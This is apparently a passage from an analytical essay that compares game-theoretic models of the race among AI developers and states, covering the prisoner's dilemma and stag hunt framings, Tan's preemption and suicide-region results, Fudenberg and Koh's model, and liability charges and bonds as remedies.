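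When the risk is lower, a month of delay is worth less and the contest accounts for less of the hurdle. Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe, the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, and discounting and the hazard externality still account for 0.75 percentage points of that.

| Contest's share of the gap in risk | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
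|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

On average, the hazard externality explains more of the gap than the contest does at the lower risk. If all companies believed the risk was below about 11.8%, they would move at the assumed speed in this model even if arriving first earned them nothing. At 10%, for example, a month of delay removes only 0.63% of hazard, less than the 0.75% that companies would require without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, although those estimates do not assume a takeoff at full speed. If the companies' leaders hold similar estimates, a remedy aimed only at the prize would not address the main reason for their speed.

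The value of a month also depends on whether time makes development safer. Delay gives safety research longer to work but keeps dangerous systems in use for longer. At the baseline racing speed, the extra knowledge removes 10.8% of hazard a month and the extra exposure adds 2.6%. If the takeoff lasts nine months instead of 18, exposure adds 6.4%, because the same danger occurs over less time. If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no contest sensitivity makes spending 50% an equilibrium. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add exposure, and neither competing companies nor a planner acting for all of them would slow down.

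The contest remains important under many other assumptions. Gan varied the inputs one at a time, and in the cases where the risk at full speed was at least 25%, the gap shrank by 69% to 96% when the contest was removed first. This supports treating the prize as one of the main targets for a remedy if the danger is high, but it gives much less support to any particular percentage.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

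Fear is positive in all three models below, so a player that expects its rival to race will race too. People mostly disagree about whether greed is also positive, meaning that a player would still race if it were sure its rival would not.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme. Exactly one of them arrives first. The winner gets *W* and the loser gets a smaller amount *L*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning, but a country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates wins with a probability *x* of less than a half. If either accelerates, both pay an expected cost *c*. From their payoff table,

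greed = (0.5 − *x*)(*W* − *L*) − *c*

fear = (0.5 − *x*)(*W* − *L*).

The shared cost *c* cancels out of the fear term here too, because either country can trigger it alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is smaller than (0.5 − *x*)(*W* − *L*) and a coordination game if it is larger.

That expression is the expected gain from accelerating, which can be much smaller than the prize. Suppose that winning is worth 10 and losing 2, and that each country wins 50% of the time if both make the same choice. If a country that holds back alone still wins 20% of the time, the gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so any expected cost above 2.4 makes cooperation an equilibrium. If it still wins 45% of the time, a cost above 0.4 is enough. Whether cooperation is an equilibrium therefore depends on how much accelerating improves the odds, as well as on how much the winner would gain, which people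 who argue for racing often stress.

Despite the report's title, Abraham and colleagues say that whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how the United States and China judge the danger. Even if both judged it large enough for cooperation, they add, each would need a way to verify what the other was doing.

They also extend the model to a race of many rounds, in which the countries earn something from incremental progress while they wait, and this can bring the dilemma back. Suppose each round has a 90% chance of ending without the final technology, so the countries can expect nine rounds of interim earnings before it arrives. If a lone accelerator earns 1 more per round than it would under mutual restraint, and each country sticks to one strategy throughout, acceleration gains another 9 in total. The expected cost would then have to exceed 11.4 instead of 2.4 to make restraint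 an equilibrium. A company with a growing business in AI services may be in this position. If careful development were more profitable in the meantime, interim earnings would favor restraint instead.

In contrast, Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, conclude that states racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. People who want the United States to race assume that the first state to build such a system would gain a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about their survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that these same assumptions imply that racing is extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack before the project was finished. A system able to defeat every army would threaten its own makers' survival if they lost control of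 it. And the few people in command of it could overthrow their own government.

In their illustrative table, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. (This assumes the first payoff in each cell is the column player's, the only reading that fits their argument.) Greed is −8 and fear is 1. By the formula above, a state would hold back if it saw even an 11% chance that its rival would do the same, so mistrust would hardly be a problem with payoffs like these.

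Another of their examples requires far more trust. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if it does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, and cares only about avoiding these two outcomes, it will build. It would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too. This is also a trust dilemma, because the United States would have no reason to take the 10% risk if it were certain China would hold back. Katzke and Futerman make a good case for the sign of greed under their assumptions, but the amount of trust needed could be anywhere between the levels in these two examples.

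A philosophy teacher's 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reduces the disagreement to a single ratio. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. If somebody does, there is a probability *q* that the winner loses control of it, which costs each side *D*. Otherwise the winner gains *W* and the loser loses the same amount. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. So

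greed = (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*

fear = (1 − *q*)*W*.

Greed is negative and the game is a stag hunt when *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). The risk must exceed 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The two-developer example is the same model with a different starting point. Mutual restraint has a payoff of 5. Relative to that, an undisputed win gains 5, and a disaster loses 15 when the shared loss is 10. The critical risk is therefore 5/(5 + 15) = 25%. The example is a prisoner's dilemma because it assumes a risk of 20%, which is below the critical level.

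The essay is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash. Ash argued that nobody could deter a rival from building such a system unless the chance of catastrophe was well above 50%, because anyone who held back would be at the mercy of those who built it. Under the formula, this threshold applies only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. The essay also points out that making defeat worse never turns a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, because a player that races alone does not lose to its rival.

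But Ash's worry does matter for trust. If the loser in the stag hunt with a shared loss of 20 also forfeits 20 when the winner's system works, greed is still −1, but fear rises from 4 to 12, and the confidence a developer needs rises from 80% to 92%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the essay also quotes, thought a treaty would fail because breaking out of it would be easy and each side would fear that the other was about to. That part of his argument applies to a stag hunt as much as to a prisoner's dilemma.

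### What divides the models

The type of game depends on the assumed size of the expected shared loss relative to what a player gains by getting ahead of a rival that holds back. Abraham and colleagues leave this open. Katzke and Futerman assume that states want to survive and attach little value to winning for its own sake, so racing against a state that isn't racing brings danger and hardly any benefit. The essay calls nine to one a conservative ratio for how much worse catastrophe is than victory is good.

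That ratio is a disputable judgement about what decision-makers value. A reader of the essay objected that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely, which would make winning worth much more. The essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, but those estimates alone don't determine whether they are in a stag hunt, because that also depends on the ratio. The claim that the AI race is definitely not a prisoner's dilemma is therefore too strong, as is the more common claim that it obviously is one.

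In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND's Philip Root (2026) shows how adding terms to a single model can change its conclusion. He begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Adding destabilising weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike makes matters worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds risks that accumulate and threaten both countries.

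The models also differ in what restraint means. In the RAND model, two countries that hold back still get the technology, but by a safer route. With the numbers used above, each expects (10 + 2)/2 = 6. Suppose instead that restraint meant never building the technology, with a payoff of 0. A lone accelerator would expect 8.4 − *c*, so the shared cost *c* would have to exceed 8.4, not 2.4, for restraint to be an equilibrium. If *c* were below 6, both countries would prefer racing to a permanent ban. An agreement to go slowly is therefore stable at shared costs between 2.4 and 8.4, but a permanent ban is not.

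Finally, all three models assume that one racer creates all the danger. The essay's author acknowledges in a reply to a reader that this assumption matters. If a misaligned system built by the loser could also cause a catastrophe, restraint could become the dominant strategy at high levels of risk. This happens in the two-developer example when a second racer raises the chance of disaster to 30% and the shared loss exceeds 35. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) also questions the premise of the race, arguing that going fast is not clearly good for a player even from a selfish point of view. If this is right, players race because they misjudge their own payoffs, and better evidence could stop them without any change to the prize or the penalties.

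### From diagnosis to remedy

A charge on racing lowers greed and fear by the same amount, while assurance changes neither. The tests therefore narrow the remedies worth trying, though several can apply to the same race.

| Diagnosis | What keeps the players racing | Candidate remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Greed and fear positive; both fall sharply without the contest | Arriving first takes the prize from the rival | Guarantee the loser a share of the prize, or charge for speed |
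| Greed and fear positive; greed turns negative if players count their rivals' losses | Much of the harm falls on others | Liability or another private charge, which must exceed fear to rule out mutual racing |
| Greed negative, fear positive | Each expects the other to race | Monitoring and verified commitments |
| Greed positive, fear negative | Each hopes that the other will give way | A charge greater than greed; assurances alone would invite the other to race |
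| Greed and fear positive, but the players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint | Outsiders bear the harm | A charge or a common rule set on the outsiders' behalf |
| Greed changes sign within the range of credible risk estimates | The players may underestimate the danger | Shared evidence about the risk, before or alongside other remedies |

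## When a shared catastrophe deters racing and when it does not

In the two-developer example, a larger shared loss lowers greed but does not change fear. Tan makes the stronger claim that if a disaster would hurt every player, its size has no effect on when they deploy a dangerous system. Fudenberg and Koh, however, find that firms can stop racing voluntarily if the risk is high enough. The two results are compatible. Which one applies depends mainly on whether a player who holds back makes a disaster less likely.

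### Leading and following

In Tan's game, the value *V* of the prize changes at random over time, and the game ends when one of the two players deploys. The leader pays the investment cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader gets a share 1 − *S* of the prize while the follower gets *S*. With probability 1 − π it causes a disaster that costs each player *D*. The expected payoffs are

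leader: *L* = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *F* = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

Tan expects *S* to be close to 0, because whoever had artificial general intelligence (AGI) first would dominate in every field.

A player who expects the rival to deploy compares leading with following. The difference is

*L* − *F* = (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*.

The expected disaster loss drops out of the comparison because the player suffers it either way. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. It requires the disaster to be equally likely whoever deploys. Each player compares only their own two payoffs, so the loss would cancel even if a disaster harmed one player ten times as much as the other.

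Three thresholds follow from these payoffs:

- At the preemption threshold, leading is as good as following (*L* = *F*), which gives *V* = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π).
- At the survival threshold, the leader breaks even (*L* = 0), which gives *V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π).
- At the planner's threshold, the two players together break even (*L* + *F* = 0), which gives *V* = (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*) / π.

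In the deployment example, *I* is 1, π is 0.8 and the follower gets nothing. Only the first threshold stays the same as the shared loss grows:

| Shared loss | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Planner's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 11.25 |
| 40 | 1.25 | 11.25 | 21.25 |

The thresholds assume a fixed probability of safe deployment, but in Tan's model this probability rises with the time τ spent on safety research, according to π = 1 − *e*<sup>−λτ</sup>. If the learning rate λ is 0.2 a year, it takes about eight years to reach 80% and another three and a half to reach 90%. At 90%, the thresholds for a shared loss of 10 fall to 1.11, 2.22 and 3.33. Waiting therefore has a value that the thresholds leave out, and Tan leaves calculating it to later research. The survival threshold is the lowest prize at which deploying is not a loss,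 and the prize may meet it well before the best time to deploy.

### The suicide region

With a shared loss of 10 and a prize between 1.25 and 3.75, a player who expects the rival to deploy will deploy first, despite expecting to lose by it. Tan calls this range the suicide region. It exists whenever the preemption threshold is below the survival threshold. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, gives the correct condition:

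*D* > *IS* / ((1 − 2*S*)(1 − π)), for *S* below a half.

If the follower gets nothing, the right-hand side is 0, so any shared loss creates a suicide region. If the follower gets a quarter of the prize and the other numbers stay the same, the shared loss has to exceed 2.5 to create one.

Tan's proof ends with a different condition, *D* > (π*V*(1 − 2*S*) − *I*) / (1 − π). This cannot be right, because it depends on the current prize and neither threshold does. When *S* is 0, the condition holds exactly when the current prize is below the survival threshold. At a prize of 5, for example, it requires a shared loss above 15. The deployment example does not meet this requirement, yet it has a suicide region.

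Tan also concludes, correctly, that the region grows with the shared loss, but the proof has a sign error. It measures the region's width as the preemption threshold minus the survival threshold, which is negative and falls as the loss grows. The width should be the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold. In the example, this is 0.25*D*, or 2.5 for a shared loss of 10 and 5 for a loss of 20.

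In every row of the table, players who expect each other to deploy will do so if the prize is above 1.25, so a wider suicide region does not mean more racing. The region widens because a larger shared loss makes more of those deployments unprofitable. For example, leading with a prize of 5 is worth 1 if the shared loss is 10 and −1 if it is 20.

Firms also race at an expected loss in a model with a different structure. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) let firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. As UChicago News explains in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they do so because a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not that firm caused it.

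### Believing oneself safer

The disaster loss no longer cancels if a player thinks the rival's system would be more dangerous. Suppose that a player puts the chance of safe deployment at 0.80 for its own system and 0.75 for the rival's. Following is now worth −0.25 × 10 = −2.5 instead of −2, so deploying first has an extra advantage of 0.5. Tan calls this the saviour premium. With *S* at 0 it equals *D*(π<sub>self</sub> − π<sub>rival</sub>), and the preemption threshold becomes

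(*I* − *D*(π<sub>self</sub> − π<sub>rival</sub>)) / π<sub>self</sub> = (1 − 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.625.

A difference of five percentage points halves the threshold. Both players may believe they are the safer one, although at most one can be right. Tan argues that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified competing at the frontier by claiming to be safer or more responsible than their rivals.

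The shared loss matters again, but it now speeds up deployment. If it were 20, the threshold would be zero, and a player would deploy a system of no value to stop the rival from deploying a less safe one. If the player thinks the rival's system is safer, the shared loss slows deployment instead. With a shared loss of 10 and an estimated safety of 0.85 for the rival's system, the threshold rises to 1.875.

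Tan concludes that a warning shot, a limited AI disaster that alarms everyone, would not slow the race unless it led to new rules on liability or prize-sharing. It might even speed the race up, because a player who came to fear disaster more would be more eager to act before a careless rival did. But Tan assumes that an accident would change only the players' estimate of how bad a disaster would be. They might also conclude that disasters are more likely than they had thought. If both players lowered their estimate of the probability of safe deployment from 0.8 to 0.5, the preemption threshold would rise from 1.25 to 2. This would deter racing somewhat, but the increase is small compared with that in the survival threshold, which would rise from 3.75 to 12.

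### Waiting is also an equilibrium

We can use the preemption threshold to work out what a player should do if the rival is about to deploy, but not to predict whether the rival will. In one example, the prize is 3, which is in the suicide region. The players choose once, at the same time, and if both try to deploy, a coin toss decides who deploys first.

| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −2, −0.6 |
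| **A deploys** | −0.6, −2 | −1.3, −1.3 |

Mutual deployment and mutual waiting are both equilibria, so this is a stag hunt, with greed at −0.6 and fear at 0.7.

In this one-shot version, greed equals *L* and fear equals half of *L* − *F*. The three thresholds are therefore the prize values at which the game changes type:

| Prize | Type of game | What a player does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.25 | No race | Waits, whatever the rival does |
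| 1.25 to 3.75 | Stag hunt | Deploys only if the rival is likely enough to deploy |
| 3.75 to 6.25 | Prisoner's dilemma | Deploys, though both would be better off if neither did |
| Above 6.25 | Deadlock | Deploys, and both are better off than if neither did |

In the suicide region (the second row), the payoffs alone do not force players to deploy, although Tan writes that competition does. By the trust formula in the previous section, a player with a prize of 3 should wait if the rival is at least 54% likely to wait. With a shared loss of 20, a likelihood of 21% is enough. So the size of the catastrophe affects the decision, even though it does not affect the preemption threshold.

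Tan would probably reply that the race has already started. He distinguishes his model this way from that of Abraham and colleagues, who study the choice before a race begins. He assumes that the rival will accelerate by default and that nobody can deter this. This assumption about what the players expect of each other needs evidence.

Some evidence suggests the opposite. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked if he would support a pause that all his competitors were certain to join, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he thought so. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. These statements did not commit either man to anything, but if they were sincere, both men have the preferences of players in a stag hunt.

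Self-interest does not guarantee restraint. *The Selfish Moratorium* argues that racing to superintelligence has a negative expected value if losing control would do enough harm, and that a moratorium is then the best strategy even for a selfish state. But with a prize of 3, a moratorium is best only if the rival is likely enough to keep to it too. A large enough harm makes a moratorium stable once both sides expect it to hold, but does not create that expectation.

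### How a later deployment brings the race forward

Mutual waiting is much harder to sustain if somebody is bound to deploy eventually. Suppose the prize grows by 0.5 a year from 2 to 4, while the chance of safe deployment stays at 0.8. The players can deploy once a year, and year 5 is their last chance. We can solve this game by backward induction, which means starting with the last year and working backwards.

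| Year | Prize | Payoff from deploying now | Payoff from waiting, if the rival also waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 3.0 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| 1 | 2.0 | −1.4 | −1.5 |

In year 5, deploying is better than waiting whatever the rival does, so both try to deploy. Each has an even chance of getting 0.2 or −2, which is worth −0.9 on average. Knowing this, each would rather deploy in year 4 for −0.2. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so both players try to deploy in year 1 and expect −1.7 each. The possible gain of 0.2 in the last year therefore causes a rush four years earlier, at a prize where deployment is a clear loss. If the players could act more often, the same reasoning would apply at lower prizes, almost down to 1.25.

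The rush depends on the last year, because if the prize stopped growing at 3.5, nobody would want to deploy alone, and waiting forever would be an equilibrium again. More general work on timing games supports this. According to *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015), an advantage from moving first triggers preemption when no later equilibrium offers the players at least as much. *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2015) gives a procedure for finding the first date at which preemption becomes inevitable. There is no such date when Fudenberg and Tirole's firms can wait and adopt together.

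Uncertainty about the future can also stop players from rushing to deploy. Suppose a prize of 3 has a probability *q* of rising to 4 next year and otherwise never becomes worth deploying for. Waiting is then worth −0.9*q*, which is better than the −0.6 from deploying now as long as *q* is below two-thirds. Tan describes an earlier model by Weeds in which enough uncertainty leads both firms to delay, like marathon runners who pace one another before the final sprint.

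Progress in safety research may not prevent a race if the players can deploy at any moment. Suppose that over the same year, the prize is certain to rise from 3 to 4 and the chance of safe deployment rises from 0.8 to 0.95. If the players can deploy only once a year, waiting is worth 0.9 and deploying now is worth −0.6, so both wait. But if they can deploy at any moment, each wants to deploy slightly before the other, and deployment moves back towards the start of the year. To benefit from safer technology, they need something that stops both from deploying early.

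The number of players matters too. Tan correctly argues that the disaster loss cancels however many players there are, but with more players, it is less likely that all of them will wait. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of waiting, a player with one rival can be 90% sure that nobody else will deploy, while a player with five rivals can be only 59% sure.

Backward induction can also end a race. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that advance at a fixed speed until they choose to stop for good. A firm that stops keeps earning from the technology it has, and the danger ends when both have stopped. At some point the danger becomes so high that a firm would stop at once if its rival had already stopped. Each firm then knows that if it stops, its rival will stop too and the race will end, so neither goes further.

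In one example, advancing raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8 when the firms are level. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4 per unit of time. It reaches 0.8 after about 3.5 units, and in no equilibrium do the firms race beyond that point. If the hazard starts at 0.4, the limit falls to about 1.7 units, so greater danger means an earlier stop. The result requires each firm to see immediately when its rival stops and to be sure that the rival is rational. If firms learn of a stop slowly enough, racing until disaster is again an equilibrium.

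In Tan's game, no player can end the race by stopping. A player who declines to deploy leaves the decision to the rival and cannot respond to it.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Tan contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where the fear of a shared catastrophe is supposed to prevent war. If each side can retaliate, a state that does not strike first survives, so waiting is worth about 0. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π, which rises with *D*, the destruction a war would cause. In Tan's AI race, waiting does not protect a player from the rival's mistakes, and the threshold does not depend on *D*.

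The nuclear threshold has the same formula as the survival threshold with *S* at 0. With the numbers of the deployment example it would also be 3.75. The whole difference between 1.25 and 3.75 therefore comes from what happens if a player waits. Let *h* be the probability that the rival then deploys, and suppose that otherwise nobody ever does. If a player who deploys is sure to get in first, deploying is worthwhile once the prize exceeds

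(*I* + (1 − *h*)(1 − π)*D*) / π.

A shared loss deters a player in proportion to the chance that holding back will prevent the disaster. When the rival is certain to deploy, *h* is 1, and the disaster loss drops out of the threshold, which is then 1.25. When the rival is certain not to deploy, *h* is 0 and the threshold is 3.75. At *h* = 0.5 the threshold is 2.5, and each extra point of shared loss raises it by 0.125.

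The threat of retaliation keeps *h* low between nuclear powers because it means neither gains by striking first. Tan is right that AI developers have no built-in equivalent. A rival wins if it deploys safely, and if its deployment fails, it harms everyone no matter how they respond. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, who also denies that the two situations are analogous.

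But *h* depends on more than the technology. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals to sustain cooperation between the United States and China by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. A credible threat of that kind would lower *h*, though it would also create new dangers. Conversely, a nuclear state convinced that an attack was coming would have a high *h* and a motive to strike first.

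### When risk depends on the leader's speed

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh describe a race in which the leading firm can reduce the danger by itself. The frontier is the leading firm's capability, and the safety threshold is the level safety research has reached, which rises at a constant speed *g*.

The hazard is zero until the frontier passes the safety threshold, and then stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further past it. Until disaster strikes, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit at the rate *e*<sup>α*A* − β*B*</sup>. The effective hazard is the constant hazard rate at which racing from the safety threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual hazard.

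With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs arise partly because a firm that races instead of keeping pace with safety gains 0.5 more capability per unit of time.

If both firms race, each one's profit grows faster by only 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, because the rival's progress cancels part of the gain. When the effective hazard is below 0.5, this extra growth outweighs the danger. Firms at the safety threshold would then prefer to race, even if the rival were willing to develop safely too.

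A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up growth of 0.5 × 2 = 1. When the effective hazard is above 1, the leader gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, slowing down is worthwhile only if the rival will slow down too.

With a discount rate of 3, the firms' total payoffs per unit of initial profit are as follows when they start level at the safety threshold:

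| Effective hazard | Both race forever | Both keep pace with safety | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing, but not all-out racing |

At 0.9, firms that race each end up with about 14% less than they could have had, yet both can still get stuck racing, as in the suicide region. In the bottom row, the risk is high enough to stop the race even if the firms don't trust each other.

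Even then, the danger deters firms only if they are close to safety. Existing systems remain dangerous during a pause, so firms that have gone too far ahead would face a long wait at risk of disaster, without any growth in profits. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 beyond the threshold, the paper's formulas imply that two equally capable firms will pause for safety to catch up only if they are less than 0.062 units of capability ahead of it, which means a wait of at most about 0.12 units of time. A danger that deters firms early in a race may therefore not deter them later.

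Faster safety research reduces what a firm gives up by holding back. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a constant hazard of 0.9 is then enough to rule out all-out racing. If the hazard instead starts at zero and grows steadily with the distance from safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, because racing firms then pull ahead of safety so slowly that they face little danger for a long time.

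### Why the models disagree

The most important difference is that the leader controls the danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model. When the leader keeps to the pace of safety, *h* in the formula above falls to zero, and nobody is at risk until the rival catches up. In Tan's game, the players are equally ready to deploy, so neither can keep the other safe by waiting. Even in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger does not deter a firm that is behind. Such a firm does not affect the frontier, so slowing down would reduce its profit without making anyone safer.

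The models also differ in what a player risks by trusting its rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that slows down can speed up again if its rival races, so it loses only part of its lead if it finds out soon enough. In Tan's game, deployment is final and the follower gets nothing, so a player that wrongly trusts its rival loses the whole prize. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model falls between the two. According to UChicago News, if one company in that model can convincingly commit to more caution, its competitors should slow down in response.

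"Risk" also means different things in the two papers. Tan holds the probability of disaster fixed and increases the size of the loss. Fudenberg and Koh have no separate term for the size of the loss, because a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster. When they say that high risk stops racing, they mean a high probability of disaster per unit of time. Probability also has some effect in Tan's game, but the chance of safe deployment would have to fall from 80% to 33% to raise the preemption threshold from 1.25 to 3.

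Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions fit a race in which companies release a series of models, earn money from each and can change speed between them, whereas Tan's fit a race decided by a single deployment. The AI race could begin as the first kind and end as the second. If the companies expected that, a lead would be worth more than Fudenberg and Koh assume, because it would determine who could deploy first at the end. Restraint would then be harder to sustain from the start, for the same reason that a prize of 4 in year 5 set off a rush in year 1.

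## Setting a liability charge

A private charge deters racing because a developer can avoid it by holding back. In the two-developer example, each developer loses 10 in a disaster, whether or not it raced. Suppose a regulator also makes every developer that raced pay *K* if a disaster happens. The chance of disaster is 20%, so the expected charge for racing is 0.2*K*. As with the charges in the first section, the expected charge must be at least 1 to make mutual restraint an equilibrium, so *K* must be at least 5. To make mutual restraint the only equilibrium, the expected charge must exceed 4, so *K* must exceed 20.

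When the charge is between 5 and 20, the game is a stag hunt, but a higher charge reduces how sure a developer must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. It must be 67% sure with a charge of 10, but only 33% sure with a charge of 15. A larger shared loss also reduces the confidence needed, but it can never rule out mutual racing.

These figures assume that every racer pays in full after a disaster. If only the developer whose system failed pays, and each racer's system is equally likely to fail, the expected charge on mutual racing falls by half. A charge of 5 still makes restraint an equilibrium, but making it the only equilibrium now requires a charge of more than 40.

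### The double liability rule

Tan works out the charge for his timing game, in which the player who deploys first pays *K* if the system proves unsafe. When the follower gets none of the prize, a player who expects the rival to deploy compares

leader − follower = π*V* − *I* − (1 − π)*K*.

The shared loss has cancelled out, as it did without the charge. *K* remains because only the leader pays it. Setting the difference to zero gives a new preemption threshold:

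*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*K*) / π.

The planner's threshold is (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*) / π, and the preemption threshold equals it when the charge *K* is 2*D*. Tan calls this the double liability rule. In the deployment example, a charge of 20 raises the preemption threshold from 1.25 to 6.25.

Economists usually recommend charging people for the harm they do to others, which here would be *D*. The rule sets the charge at 2*D* because a player who expects the rival to deploy ignores its own disaster loss as well as the rival's, and the charge has to cover both.

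A player who thinks the rival may wait is already partly deterred by its own loss. Let *h* again be the probability that the rival will deploy if the player does not. Adding the charge to the deployment threshold from the previous section, and setting the result equal to the planner's threshold, gives

*K* = (1 + *h*)*D*.

The right charge is therefore 10 if the rival is sure to wait and 20 if it is sure to deploy. A regulator who charges 20 when the players trust each other will delay deployment until the prize reaches 8.75, although the planner would deploy at 6.25.

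Tan says that the charge of 2*D* eliminates the suicide region, although players who expect each other to deploy may still do so at an expected loss. With a prize of 7 and a charge of 20, for example, leading is worth −1.4 and following −2. The leader's loss comes from the charge, which moves money without destroying anything. Before the charge, the deployment is worth 0.6 to the two players together, so the planner would approve of it.

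If the leader paid the charge to the follower rather than to the regulator, half the amount would be enough. Suppose the leader has to compensate the follower for its disaster loss of 10. Waiting is then worth 0 whatever the rival does. Deploying is worth 0.8*V* − 5, the same value the planner calculates, so the threshold for *V* is 6.25 for every value of *h*. With this ordinary compensation, the regulator doesn't need to know what the players expect of each other. The scheme works only if the leader can still pay after the disaster and money can make up for the loss.

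The 2 in Tan's rule is the number of players. With three players and a charge paid to the regulator, the rule becomes 3*D*. If a disaster also harms people outside the race, the charge has to include their losses.

### What triggers the charge

Tan's formula and his description of the policy imply different charges. In the formula, the leader pays only if the system causes a disaster. In the text, the leader posts capital before deployment and forfeits it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. A developer that deploys without a certificate then loses the bond for sure, so the bond should equal the expected charge:

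bond = 2(1 − π)*D* = 2 × 0.2 × 10 = 4.

A regulator who combined the amount from one version with the trigger from the other would make a large mistake:

| When the developer pays | Amount | Preemption threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1.25 |
| After a disaster | 4 | 2.25 |
| After a disaster | 20 | 6.25 |
| On any uncertified deployment | 4 | 6.25 |
| On any uncertified deployment | 20 | 26.25 |

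More generally, the charge multiplied by the probability of triggering it has to equal 4. A near miss, an event that could easily have become a disaster, is a possible trigger between these two. If a deployment had a 20% chance of disaster and a further 20% chance of a near miss, and either triggered the charge, a charge of 10 would be enough. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes such a trigger for AI, covering events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law could define these events by the money lost, the type of technical failure, the type of threat, or what was affected, such as critical infrastructure. But developers would have a reason to hide near misses, so somebody would have to be able to investigate them.

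The choice between a bond and a charge on disaster also depends on whether the regulator or the developer estimates the risk better. The regulator has to know π, the chance of safe deployment, to set the bond correctly. If π were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the bond would have to be 10 instead of 4. A charge on disaster stays at 20 in both cases, because the developer multiplies it by its own estimate of the risk. But that estimate may be too low. A developer that puts π at 0.95 expects to pay only 1, and its preemption threshold is 2.1, compared with 5.3 under a bond of 4. Trout expects underestimates to be common among the leaders, because the companies most inclined to dismiss the risk are likely to get ahead.

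If the trigger is a missing certificate, the bond's effectiveness also depends largely on how reliable the certificate is. Developers with a certificate pay nothing, so they are free to race each other. This does little harm if certified systems are safe with probability 0.99, because the preemption threshold is then 1.01 and the planner's is 1.21. If certifiers approve systems that are safe with probability 0.8, the thresholds return to 1.25 and 6.25, and the bond has no effect.

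### Collecting the money in advance

Tan proposes keeping the capital out of the developer's reach, either in escrow, where an independent custodian holds it in a separate account, or through a catastrophe bond, where a legally independent company holds it. In both cases, the developer gets its money back once its deployment has proved safe, and somebody has to decide when that is. Tan models the trigger on catastrophe bonds for cyberattacks, which pay out when an incident reaches some measurable size, without waiting for a full count of the damage. In ordinary catastrophe bonds, outside investors supply the capital and lose it if the event occurs. A developer using one of those would bear the charge only through the return it had to offer investors.

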